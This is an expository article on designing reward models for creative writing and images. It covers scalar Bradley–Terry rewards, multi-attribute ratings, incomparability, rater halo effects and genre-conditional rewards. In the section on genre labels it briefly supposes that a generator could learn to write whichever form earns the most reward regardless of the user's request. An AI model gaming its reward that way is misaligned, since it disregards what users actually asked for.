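# Conditional and multi-attribute rewards for creative generation

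## What a single creative score is and what it leaves out

Developers usually finish training a language model or image generator by having it produce outputs, scoring them, and making the high-scoring kind more likely. For a maths problem, the score can come from checking the answer. A poem has no answer to check, so developers train a second model, called the reward model, on the judgments of readers (or of AI systems standing in for them) and use its scores to train the generator. Researchers call the generator being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt.

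A creative score is usually a single number, called a scalar reward. It ranks any two outputs against each other or scores them equally, even if they are a sonnet and a prose poem, or a well-made poem with nothing new in it and a rough one built on a strange idea. Some methods try to avoid this. A multi-attribute reward gives separate scores for qualities such as craft and originality. A conditional reward scores the same work differently depending on a stated genre, style or reader. Both can still be reduced to a scalar reward, so this section explains how that works first.

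### From pairs of works to a number

The raw data are usually pairs: a reader sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that also serves to rate sports teams, supposes that each output i has a hidden score r_i, and that the chance of a reader picking i over j depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(i over j) = σ(r_i − r_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

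If two stories have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A story that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) fit such a model to stories in *LitBench*. They added one layer on top of a language model so that it returned a number instead of a next word, then adjusted all its weights to minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r is a story's score. This loss is large when the story the reader rejected has the higher score, and close to zero when the chosen story scores much higher.

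The model scores each story separately, so the scores put the stories in a total order, with ties allowed. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, even if most readers preferred C when they compared it with A directly. When neither of two works reliably wins, the formula can represent this only by giving them the same score. The fitted scores are therefore equal whether readers split evenly because two poems are equally good, because half of them love sonnets and half can't stand them, or because they found the question senseless and picked at random.

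The policy then trains on the number. It writes several outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The score is the only information about the outputs that the reward gives the policy, so the update treats two poems with the same score alike even if they differ in every line. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy this way for 100 steps with GRPO, which scores each output against others for the same prompt. The policy rose from 15.2 to 21.4 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test. Another language model judged the test, so the gain from training on one overall verdict was measured by another overall verdict.

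### How well one score predicts readers

LitBench is the largest public test of the idea for fiction. Fein and colleagues took stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and vote on them. They counted a story as preferred only if it had clearly more upvotes than its rival even though it was posted later. They also balanced the pairs by length, because about 65% of the winners were the longer story. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Their best Bradley–Terry model and their best generative reward model, a language model that reads both stories and picks the winner, each matched the votes on 78% of test pairs. The best judge without special training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, reached 73%.

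The result weakens outside Reddit. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowd-workers to choose between the stories their reward model ranked best and worst. The workers agreed with the model 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues take this as validation, but the margin is thin for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-ranked stories. On five older collections of writing judgments, most of them about machine-written or edited text, the same reward model scored between 47% and 67%, and on four of the five it was within four points of 50%. On LitBench itself, Li and colleagues found that six openly available general-purpose reward models scored between 57% and 70%, and their own best model scored just under 70%. The 78% came from models trained only on LitBench pairs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

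*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task. Each of the 1,133 items in its benchmark, StoryRMB, has a prompt and four stories, and the reward model must pick the preferred story, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best among the existing models tested, at 66.3%, while four of the eight ready-made reward models did worse than guessing. Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs. It reached 75.0% with Qwen3-8B as the base model, but only 61.4% with Llama 3.1 8B, which is below GPT-4o.

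Four language models scored most of the stories for creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation and relevance, and also overall. A majority vote on the overall scores set the ranking used as the right answer, and people checked it. Where the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves. Part of the 75% is therefore agreement with a machine consensus. The separate scores were used only to sort the items by the attribute that best explained each choice. GPT-4o found the preferred story 73.3% of the time where that attribute was fluency and 63.7% where it was creativity.

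The evidence conflicts on whether the use of a single score causes these errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on pairs chosen so that objective quality could not settle which was better. Standard scalar models were 52.7% accurate, compared with 81.8% for generative models that reason before they choose, though individual models ranged from 18.2% in one genre to 92% in another. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also reports a gap on expert-annotated pairs, with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model and 68.3% for a generative one. But the two kinds tied on LitBench, and when Fein and colleagues made the generative model write out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell to 72%. A generative model that must pick a winner also still has the scalar model's problem, because it cannot decline to choose.

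These percentages can't show whether one scale is enough. Every item in LitBench and StoryRMB has a winner by design, and Fein and colleagues discarded pairs with similar vote counts. A reward model could therefore get every item right and still be wrong about all the pairs in which neither work is better. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that their own data reduce creative quality to "a single axis of comparison".

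### Four poems

An invented example shows what a single score leaves out. Four poems answer the same prompt, and each has a score for craft and a score for originality. Poem A+ is a light revision of poem A that makes one image fresher.

| Poem | Craft | Originality | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sonnet | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B, free verse | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |
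| A+, A revised | 5 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The last column is a weighted sum that gives each attribute half the weight. It ranks all the poems, with A+ first, A and B tied for second, then C, then D.

The two middle columns support only a partial order of the poems, based on dominance. One poem dominates (or Pareto-dominates) another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A, B and C each dominate D, and A+ dominates A. None of A, B and C dominates another, so dominance doesn't rank them against each other.

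Even when neither option dominates the other, one can be clearly better. A poem at (5, 1.9) does not dominate one at (1, 2), but hardly anybody would hesitate between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates, since the cake is better in at least one respect, but the choice is not hard. So when neither A nor B dominates, one may still be better, they may be equally good, or they may be related in some other way.

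### Neither better nor equal

The something else is incomparability. Two works are incomparable, in the wide sense that suits reward design, when neither is better and they are not equally good either. It sounds like a long way of saying "equal". The small-improvement argument shows that it isn't. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa and gives it this form:

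1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good.

If two things are equally good, whatever is better than one of them is better than the other. Suppose a reader of broad taste, after some thought, ranks neither the sonnet (A) nor the free verse (B) above the other. If that were a tie, one fresher image in the sonnet (A+) would break it. But the reader could plausibly agree that A+ improves on A and still be no nearer to ranking it against B. The equal-weight score cannot represent this judgment, because it gives A and B 3.5 each and A+ 3.6, so A+ must beat B.

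The same problem would appear in choice data. If readers split evenly between A and B, Bradley–Terry gives them the same score, so A+ must beat both with the same probability. No set of scores can fit the data if readers pick A+ over A nine times in ten, because the poems are otherwise identical and the improvement is easy to see, but still split evenly between A+ and B.

There are two well-known objections to this argument. The epistemicist, in Chang's sense of the word, holds that one of the poems is better or they are equal, and that the reader can't tell which. Chang replies that if you have tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and can't say which tastes better to you, it is hard to see what fact you could still be missing. This reply works for taste but is less secure for poems, where a reader may well have missed something. *The small improvement argument* (Espinoza, 2008) objects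 that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since "better than" may just be vague, with A and B a borderline case. If the epistemicist is right, there is a true ranking for a reward model to learn, and the model's errors are ordinary errors. On the other views, some pairs have no ranking that is definitely true, but a scalar reward ranks them anyway.

Chang goes further and argues that some of these pairs stand in a fourth relation, beside better, worse and equal. Chang calls it parity, and keeps the word "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation. Chang's argument can be applied to the four poems. Lowering A's craft a little at a time, to (4.9, 2), then (4.8, 2) and so on, eventually gives D at (2, 2). B is plainly better than D, so B and D are comparable. Chang assumes that in cases like this a small change in one respect cannot turn a comparable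 pair into an incomparable one, so B must be comparable with every poem in the chain, including A. But the small-improvement argument has already ruled out better, worse and equal, so some other relation must hold between A and B. This resembles the old puzzle about which grain of sand makes a heap, and *Heaps and Chains* (Elson, 2014) argues that it is a case of that puzzle, with "is comparable with" as the vague term. The paper also argues that Chang's defence against vagueness covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

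Reward design does not have to settle the dispute over parity. It needs only Wang's narrower point that using a single reward function means assuming that every pair of options is either ranked or tied. Wang adds that switching to separate scores and comparing options by dominance does not solve this by itself. Dominance leaves A and B unranked, but it would also leave them unranked if they were equally good.

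### The category a poem is read in

Whoever gave the sonnet a 2 for originality was presumably comparing it with other poems. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in *Categories of Art* (1970) that a work's aesthetic properties depend on the category in which one perceives it. Standard features help make a work a member of a category, and viewers take them for granted. The features that strike people as expressive are those that vary freely within the category. Contra-standard features count against membership and tend to shock.

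Walton's best-known example is a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* moulded in relief, each with a different surface. People there would see Picasso's own canvas as a perfectly flat guernica, and the flatness we ignore would be its most noticeable feature. Walton supposes that the picture, which we find violent and vital, would strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless", in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020).

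Walton was wary of extending this to literature in 1970, because we don't perceive a poem's wit the way we see a canvas's colour. In *Aesthetic Properties* (2020) he accepts a close analogue, in which a reader experiences a text as a lyric poem or a detective story, and its features are standard or not relative to that category. Poem A has fourteen rhymed lines. Someone reading it as a sonnet notices the rhyme less and attends to what the poet did within the form. Among free verse, the rhyme is its most noticeable feature and may seem quaint or defiant. The poem's scores of 5 and 2 could therefore change with the category it is read in, even though its words stay the same.

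Walton holds that there are correct and incorrect categories for a work, and that the history of its making helps to decide between them. So we can't simply pick the category that makes a poem look best, and a reward that changes with genre can be wrong about the genre as well as the poem.

A and B start as works in different forms with different merits. Any working system eventually uses training to make some poems more likely than others, and gives one poem to a user who asked for one. At which step, if any, do A and B become points on a single scale? It may happen when the raters fill in their forms, when the reward model takes account of the genre or the reader, when somebody chooses the weights, during training, or only at the final pick.

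## Choosing attributes and collecting separate ratings

The four-poem example depends on two assumptions, that craft and originality are the right attributes and that a rater can score one without thinking of the other. A developer has to choose the attributes first, then make sure they are rated separately. If the attributes leave out something readers care about, no later step can recover it. Separate ratings matter because raters who score every attribute from one overall impression reduce the sonnet and the free-verse poem to points on a single scale, before any reward model is trained.

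### What a list of criteria misses

Researchers have chosen attributes in different ways. Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, took six criteria from social-science work on what makes a story good: relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, collected 126 suggestions from eight writers and writing teachers and merged them into 14 questions. Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues (2024), in *Pron vs Prompt*, started from the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. Each list looks sensible, but none comes with an estimate of how much of readers' taste it covers.

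Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure this. They collected 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from short stories and jokes to patents and mathematics, with records of whether gatekeepers accepted them, juries picked them or crowds voted them up. From these they made 42 prediction tasks, and for each task they built two kinds of predictor. The criteria model uses only a text's scores on a list of named criteria. Language models proposed most of the criteria after looking at examples, then scored every text on them, except where a short program could do the check. For stories, the strongest criteria included whether the rhythm holds when read aloud and whether "micro-tension keeps pages turning". The direct model is a language model trained on the texts and their outcomes. It returns one score, and could also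 use the criterion scores if they helped.

Spangher and colleagues report the results as AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen story that readers voted up than to a randomly chosen story they didn't. Guessing gets .5 and a perfect model gets 1.

A model with 8 criteria reached .607 on upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, the forum behind LitBench, and one with 144 reached .665. To estimate what a longer search would add, Spangher and colleagues used capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish a lake holds from how often they catch the same ones twice. The estimated ceiling was .668, so a longer search would add at most about .003. The direct model reached about .79.

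Some of the direct model's lead has nothing to do with writing. A model trained on raw text can pick up on the time of day a story went online, or learn that horror prompts attract both first-person narrators and upvotes. As Spangher and colleagues corrected for up to 70 such spurious features, the direct model's AUC fell from .79 towards .73. They estimate that the criteria account for 57% of readers' common preference. This matches (.665 − .5) / (.79 − .5), so it appears to use the uncorrected AUC. Using .73 instead, the share would be about 72%.

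They also tested other possible explanations for the gap. More flexible formulas for combining the criteria made no difference. They estimate that an ideal judge of the criteria would add at most .031 on any task, which is about a quarter of a gap of .125 but about half of a gap of .065.

Splitting a list of criteria by genre may not recover what the list misses. If horror readers and comedy readers want different things, a separate set of criteria for each should predict better than one pooled set. Spangher and colleagues fitted separate criteria models to the subfields they could identify and pooled the results. On story upvotes, the gap to the direct model was .126, compared with .124 for a single criteria model. This doesn't prove that the genres share a standard, since the subfields may have been too coarse and each separate model may have had too few stories to learn from.

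The criteria did as well as the direct model at predicting which stories experts would put on best-of lists. Across all the fields, expert selections were the easiest to describe with criteria and crowd votes the hardest, and the gap between the two methods tended to grow with the number of people judging. Expert picks were often harder to predict by any method, which leaves less predictable signal for a list of criteria to miss, though Spangher and colleagues found no general link between predictability and the relative size of the gap. Developers writing for anthologists, unlike those writing for a crowd, may be able to rely on such a list.

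These results weaken the case for replacing one score with several. The direct model has every fault of a scalar reward, but it still captures more of what these readers value than 144 named criteria do. It had the higher AUC and was also better at picking stories. On prompts that several people had answered, where readers had preferred some of the stories, its top pick was a preferred story 6.1 percentage points more often than the criteria model's (95% interval 1.3 to 10.7).

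For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top choice from 22 candidate stories was a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue. It had full marks for escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria for voice. The direct model chose a first-person confession with no dialogue and the opposite marks. Each model ranked the other's top choice around tenth. The criteria model showed the same preference for escalation, payoff and dialogue across 7,236 generated stories, while the direct model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. All of these qualities can be named, and voice was already among the criteria, but a named quality also needs scores that track what readers respond to, and the model that combines the scores has to give it weight.

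A cautious design collects an overall rating alongside the ratings for each named attribute. The overall rating captures some of what the attribute list misses, but it also makes it easy to rely on a single score instead of the separate ratings.

### Merits and descriptions

The usual template for rating AI answers attribute by attribute comes from Nvidia. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 people rate 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept these five scales but changed how it collected the ratings.

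Higher ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence indicate a better answer, while complexity and verbosity describe an answer without judging its quality. Under the guidelines, raters place each answer on "a simple to complex spectrum", running from vocabulary that children understand to the language of experts. When Wang and colleagues asked their trained model what gravity is, the low-complexity answer talked about planets and tides, which would suit a beginner better than the high-complexity answer about the curvature of spacetime.

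In 2023 the Nvidia team set complexity and verbosity to their maximum of 4 when generating answers. In 2024 they found that 2 worked better, because the answers in the new data were about three times as long and a 4 now meant a much wordier answer. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) call the first three attributes evaluative and these two descriptive, and reward a model's answers only for the evaluative ones. For complexity and verbosity, the model only has to predict the judge's scores.

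Lists for fiction tend to mix the two kinds. Chhun and colleagues count complexity (how elaborate a story is) as one of six features of a good story, and average the six to rank story generators. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) borrows the same criteria but notes that whether more complexity is desirable "depends on the audience". For poems, the density of metaphor, the regularity of the metre and the darkness of the mood are all descriptions. If a sensible reader could ever want less of an attribute, it doesn't belong in a dominance test. With complexity in the test, the more elaborate of two otherwise equal stories would automatically dominate the plainer one. Such an attribute can still serve as a condition that the user asks for and the reward checks.

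### How far apart the ratings come out

Once raters have filled in the columns, a developer can check whether the columns differ. The Nvidia team published each attribute's Pearson correlation with helpfulness, where 1 means that two columns rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
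|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 |

In the 2023 data, the four attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its .8525 correlation with helpfulness), so the other three ratings add almost nothing to a prediction of how helpful a rater found an answer. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone accounts for 89%. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the better models behind the newer answers, nearly all of which were coherent, so differences in helpfulness depended more on accuracy. Using at least three raters per answer instead of one probably contributed too, since noise in single ratings weakens correlations. Complexity and verbosity, which nobody wants to maximise, remain much less correlated with helpfulness.

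Creativity correlated more strongly with overall quality (.34) in Open Assistant, a volunteer-rated collection that the Nvidia team analysed for comparison. Humour's correlation there was −.10. The mix of tasks may explain part of these results, since a joke can improve a story but spoil a formal business letter. An attribute that matters a great deal in one genre can show little correlation with quality when all the tasks are pooled.

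### Separate ratings for fiction

Chhun and colleagues used their six criteria in HANNA, a collection of 1,056 stories answering 96 prompts. Each prompt has one human story and one from each of ten generators, all weak by present standards (GPT-2 did best). Three crowd-workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on all six criteria, with the human story alongside for calibration.

Chhun and colleagues compared the criteria using Kendall's correlation, which measures how consistently two criteria put pairs of stories in the same order. It averaged .41 across the pairs of criteria, from .16 for relevance and surprise to .62 for coherence and engagement. Ignoring ties, .41 means that two criteria order about 70% of story pairs the same way. They conclude that the six criteria are non-redundant. They also call them "orthogonal", and so does *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which profiles readers from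 collections like this one. Strictly, orthogonal criteria would have correlations near zero.

When Chhun and colleagues averaged each generator's scores over all its stories, the correlations between criteria rose, and a generator that did well on one criterion tended to do well on the rest. The criteria are therefore much closer to a single scale for a developer comparing whole models than for a reader comparing two stories.

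The Torrance Test of Creative Writing, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, consists of 14 yes-or-no questions. It is named after a classic psychological test of creative thinking and uses the same four categories, with five questions on fluency and three each on flexibility, originality and elaboration. They include whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story works on more than one level of meaning, and whether its form shows originality. Three experts answered all 14 questions for each of 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 written by language models from 2023. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, while the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%, depending on the model.

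Chakrabarty and colleagues' separate answers showed that GPT-4 more often passed the originality tests, while Claude 1.3 more often passed the tests of fluency, flexibility and elaboration, a difference that a total would have hidden. Yet a story's final result is the number of tests it passes, so two stories with seven passes each get the same score even if they have no pass in common. The experts did agree more strongly on the totals, which correlated at .69, than on single questions, where agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss kappa of .41, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The two statistics aren't directly comparable, and the wide gap between the professionals and the models makes the totals easy to agree on. But averaging does cancel noise, so separate ratings are less reliable than a total.

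Other researchers drop attributes that seem to duplicate each other. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for short Persian literary texts, uses three of the four Torrance dimensions and leaves out flexibility, because earlier studies found that it correlated so closely with fluency that it was redundant. This saves the raters work, but it relies on correlations found in other people's data. Two qualities can be correlated in one collection of texts but not in another, for instance after a developer has trained a model to raise one of them.

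Marco and colleagues wanted to know which attributes the word "creative" stands for. In 2024 they had the novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 each propose 30 imaginary film titles, then write synopses for all 60. Pron wrote one synopsis per title and GPT-4 wrote two, one in English and one in Spanish, which made 180 texts. Six critics and scholars scored the attractiveness and originality of the title, style and plot separately, from 0 to 3. They also marked whether the author had a recognisable voice, and whether the text suited its genre well enough for an anthology. That last item depends on the category a work is read in, which is consistent with Walton's view. The critics and scholars rated creativity separately, and Marco and colleagues deliberately left the term undefined so that they could test how closely those ratings followed the ones for originality and attractiveness.

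Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every attribute, but the effect of the titles on GPT-4's ratings is more useful for reward design. When GPT-4 worked from Pron's titles instead of its own, its ratings rose by 57% for original style and 45% for anthology potential, both statistically significant (p = .01). Its overall creativity rating also rose, but not significantly (p = .15). A developer who had collected only the overall rating would have had no firm evidence that the better titles made a difference.

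### When five columns hold one dimension

Raters who score several attributes at once are prone to the halo effect, in which their overall impression of a piece influences each rating. A rater who loves a sonnet for its craft, for example, also gives it a higher score for originality. The halo effect is hard to spot because good writers tend to be good at several things, so scores for craft and voice would rise together even if every rater judged them separately.

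Suppose that five columns of ratings correlate like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Craft | Originality | Voice | Emotion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 1 | .8 | .8 | .8 | .8 |
| Originality | .8 | 1 | .8 | .8 | .8 |
| Voice | .8 | .8 | 1 | .8 | .8 |
| Emotion | .8 | .8 | .8 | 1 | .8 |
| Coherence | .8 | .8 | .8 | .8 | 1 |

When all the correlations equal r and the five columns have the same spread, their plain average accounts for (1 + 4r) / 5 of the total variation, which here is 84%. The other 16% contains all the differences between attributes, such as craft and voice or emotion and coherence, as well as some noise. If a fifth of the variation in each column were independent rater error, that error would account for the entire 16%, and the five columns would all measure the same thing.

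Correlations like these also make dominance more common. With five independent columns, one of two randomly drawn stories dominates the other only about 6% of the time (2 × ½⁵). With correlations of .8 and normally distributed scores, this rises to about 58%. Because of the rating form, a method meant to leave incomparable works unranked would then rank most pairs.

HANNA's ratings show signs of a halo effect. Chhun and colleagues estimated the reliability of each criterion, which is roughly the share of the variation in the averaged rating that comes from the story and not from who rated it. Reliability was .29 for coherence and .46 for engagement. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the correlation between the ratings shouldn't exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities, about .37. The published correlation is .62. The comparison is rough, because .62 is a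 rank correlation among stories for the same prompt and the reliabilities cover the whole collection. Still, the most likely reason for such a large excess is that the same three people rated each story on both criteria, so their liking for the story, or their general generosity, pushed both ratings in the same direction.

Language models show a similar halo effect when they act as raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on its five official competencies. Sunkavalli then fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's quality, each judge's strictness and each competency's difficulty, and measured how the residuals of the five sub-scores correlated with one another. This residual halo averaged .264 and ranged from .15 to .49 across judges.

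Sunkavalli leaves open whether people show less halo than the models. In Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison, trained human raters averaged .148, so the models looked worse, but the humans had graded English essays on a different set of traits. When Sunkavalli had the models grade those same essays on the same traits, and fitted the models and humans together, the humans showed more halo. On one set of essays, the median model had .19 and the two human raters had .36 and .47. On the other, the median model had .37 and the human raters had .53 and .59. The same humans had ranged from 0 to .26 when Sunkavalli fitted them without the models. The statistic varies too much with the fitting to establish who has more halo.

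There is better evidence that collecting ratings separately reduces halo. When Sunkavalli asked for each competency in a separate call, median residual halo across six cheaper models fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six. The texts were school essays, graded with a far more explicit rubric than any a poetry editor uses, so the gain may be smaller for poetry. The method also requires five calls per text instead of one. With human raters, the equivalent is to have different people rate each attribute, but in HelpSteer, HANNA, the Torrance-based test and *Pron vs Prompt*, each rater rated every attribute.

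### What filtering for agreement removes

Developers usually clean their ratings before training, often by removing disagreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used up to five raters per answer but kept only the three who agreed most. They dropped about 10% of the samples because raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Together, the checks removed about half of the ratings and raised the measure of agreement on helpfulness from .47 to .79. The team had found that noisy ratings make it harder for a reward model to learn what earns a higher score. They also acknowledge that raters can differ because of individual preference rather than a misunderstanding of the task, and say they chose the two-point limit with this in mind.

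Image comparisons can be filtered more strictly. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained an image reward model on 1.17 million comparisons. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence above 95% were used for training. Choices collected from users of the image generator Midjourney were exempt from this threshold. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the previous version of the dataset, which Ma and colleagues present as a gain in reliability.

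Both steps select for taste as well as for care. Someone who shares the artists' preferences on 90% of pairs passes the entry test 96% of the time, while an equally attentive person who agrees with them on 70% passes only 24% of the time. Suppose that a fifth of the qualified annotators prefer harsh, clashing images. On pairs where this preference matters, the vote splits about 80 to 20. If "confidence" means the share of annotators who chose the winner, such a pair is kept only if the vote is unanimous, since even 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7%. With ten annotators, that happens about one time in ten, almost always in the majority's favour. The remaining data therefore gives a reward model no evidence that the minority exists, because it contains only pairs on which everyone agrees and pairs for which the panel happened to include nobody from the minority.

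Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of HPSv3 in *Position*, arguing that disagreement is "precisely where unconventional and anti-aesthetic preferences would appear". They add that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40, and they link the narrowing to low scores for images that are ugly because the prompt asked for it. HPSv3 can express uncertainty by predicting a spread around each score. But a wide spread, like the tied scores that Bradley–Terry gives to an even vote, could mean either that the annotators were careless or that they belonged to two groups with different preferences.

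Filtering removes real noise, and developers do need to discard some careless votes. To tell a careless vote from a minority taste, though, a developer needs the rater's record over many pairs, not just one. Careless votes show no consistent preference, while someone who likes harsh images will choose them repeatedly. This check requires enough ratings from each person, which is a problem for a dataset like HelpSteer2, where about 1,000 raters seldom saw the same answers. The dataset must also keep every vote and record who cast it.

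## Making the reward depend on genre and style

Raters can disagree about a poem because their tastes differ or because they read it as belonging to different genres. A conditional reward addresses the second cause by scoring the same poem differently as a sonnet than as free verse, an approach that Walton's argument supports. Developers can specify the genre in several ways, some of which make the reward depend on it much more strongly than others.

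### Ways to state the genre

The simplest way is to rely on the prompt. Reward models for text normally read the prompt along with the output, so a model that receives "write a sonnet about the sea" could apply the standards of sonnets from the prompt alone. But training doesn't guarantee this. If vivid, fluent writing wins most pairs in every genre, the model can fit the data well while almost ignoring the prompt.

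An explicit label makes the genre a separate input. The network in *Towards Artistic Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2023) extracts an artwork's style and combines it with the other features used to compute the score. Replacing the style with that of a different artwork lowered the predicted score and increased the error. The network therefore uses the style, but it may not apply a different standard to each one, because mismatched inputs alone could lower the score. The dataset in *Paintings and Drawings Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes for Various Artistic Categories* (2024) uses categories earlier, when people rate the images. Its makers worked with about 60 artists and students to divide painting into 24 categories and write scoring criteria for the attributes in each category.

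A label can come from the request or from the output, and the choice matters when the two differ. Suppose a user asks for a sonnet and the generator writes good free verse. If the label comes from the request, the poem scores poorly because it isn't a sonnet. If it comes from the output, as in the 2023 network, the poem scores well as free verse, and training could teach the generator to use whichever form gets the highest reward, regardless of the request.

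A more flexible method has a language model write new criteria for each request. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues) uses this method for testing. A model writes five criteria per request, and evaluators score the response on each using a ten-point scale. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to provide a training reward. Its instructions tell the model to emphasise plot, character and pacing for long fiction, logic and evidence for long non-fiction, and concision, uniqueness and emotional impact for poems and slogans. For the request "Blessings for a friend's daughter's wedding", the model wrote criteria for emotional resonance, creativity, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and aesthetic appeal.

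A second model then compares two responses using the five criteria, which depend on the genre, and picks a winner. It returns no scores for the separate criteria and cannot call the pair undecided. A response earns +2 if it beats another response to the same prompt and −2 if it loses.

Genre also affects this reward through fixed penalties. The policy loses 5 points if it writes an outline before a short piece such as a poem, or fails to write one before a long piece such as a novel. The judge never sees the outline, but the penalty for breaking this rule outweighs the judge's verdict on the piece itself. A poem that wins its comparison but began with an outline earns 2 − 5 = −3, while a losing poem without an outline earns −2. Pieces of the wrong length incur a further penalty.

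The judge built on Qwen3-8B reached 80.7% on LitBench, against 78% for Fein and colleagues' best models. But Wei and colleagues describe their figure as agreement with commercial language models, while the 78% measures agreement with readers' votes. They also fine-tuned their judge on LitBench pairs and don't report results for a judge fine-tuned the same way without the written criteria. The criteria make the judge's standards easier to inspect, but nobody has shown that they improve its accuracy.

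*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), by contrast, uses the same 13 criteria for all creative writing, introducing one every 100 training steps. Genre still affects the score for narrative voice, which depends on whether the voice suits the story's tone and genre. Originality is added last so that the policy doesn't sacrifice coherence for novelty. That order makes more sense for a detective story than for nonsense verse.

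Training a separate reward model for each genre keeps their standards furthest apart. The standards for thrillers then can't affect the scores for sonnets, but each model has less data to learn from, and the separate subfield models that Spangher and colleagues fitted did not close the gap left by their criteria. The models' scores also have no common zero, so a developer can't directly compare a thriller's score with a sonnet's. A single model that reads the prompt has the same problem, though it is harder to see.

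### Scores that mean nothing across prompts

Write x for the prompt and y₁ and y₂ for two outputs. With the prompt included, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(y₁ over y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Now take any function c(x) that depends only on the prompt, and add it to the reward, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The difference between two outputs for the same prompt becomes

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

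A reward model could add 100 points to every answer to a sonnet prompt and subtract 50 from every answer to a thriller prompt without changing its predicted probabilities for readers' choices or its training loss. Collecting more pairs doesn't resolve this ambiguity as long as both works in each pair answer the same prompt.

If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem with a program. A trained network still scores both, but the level of its scores from one prompt to the next depends on its starting weights and how it generalises, not on readers' choices. A single choice also doesn't show how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which preference is stronger.

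For much of training, a genre isn't disadvantaged by scoring lower than others. Suppose that three sonnets written for one prompt score 5, 6 and 7, and three thrillers written for another score 1, 2 and 3. GRPO subtracts each group's average, which leaves −1, 0 and 1 in both groups. The four-point difference between the groups therefore has no effect, and the policy learns to write better sonnets when asked for sonnets and better thrillers when asked for thrillers. Under other training methods, adding a constant to every score for a prompt still doesn't change which policy is best, because a policy can't choose its prompts.

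*Poolwise* (2026) sorts common uses of reward models by whether adding the same offset to the scores of all answers to a prompt affects them. The offset doesn't affect comparing two outputs for one prompt or picking the best of several, but it does affect keeping the top fraction of outputs across prompts. For example, a developer who pools the six pieces above and keeps those that score at least 4 will have all the sonnets and no thrillers. A different offset would be equally consistent with the data and would reverse the result.

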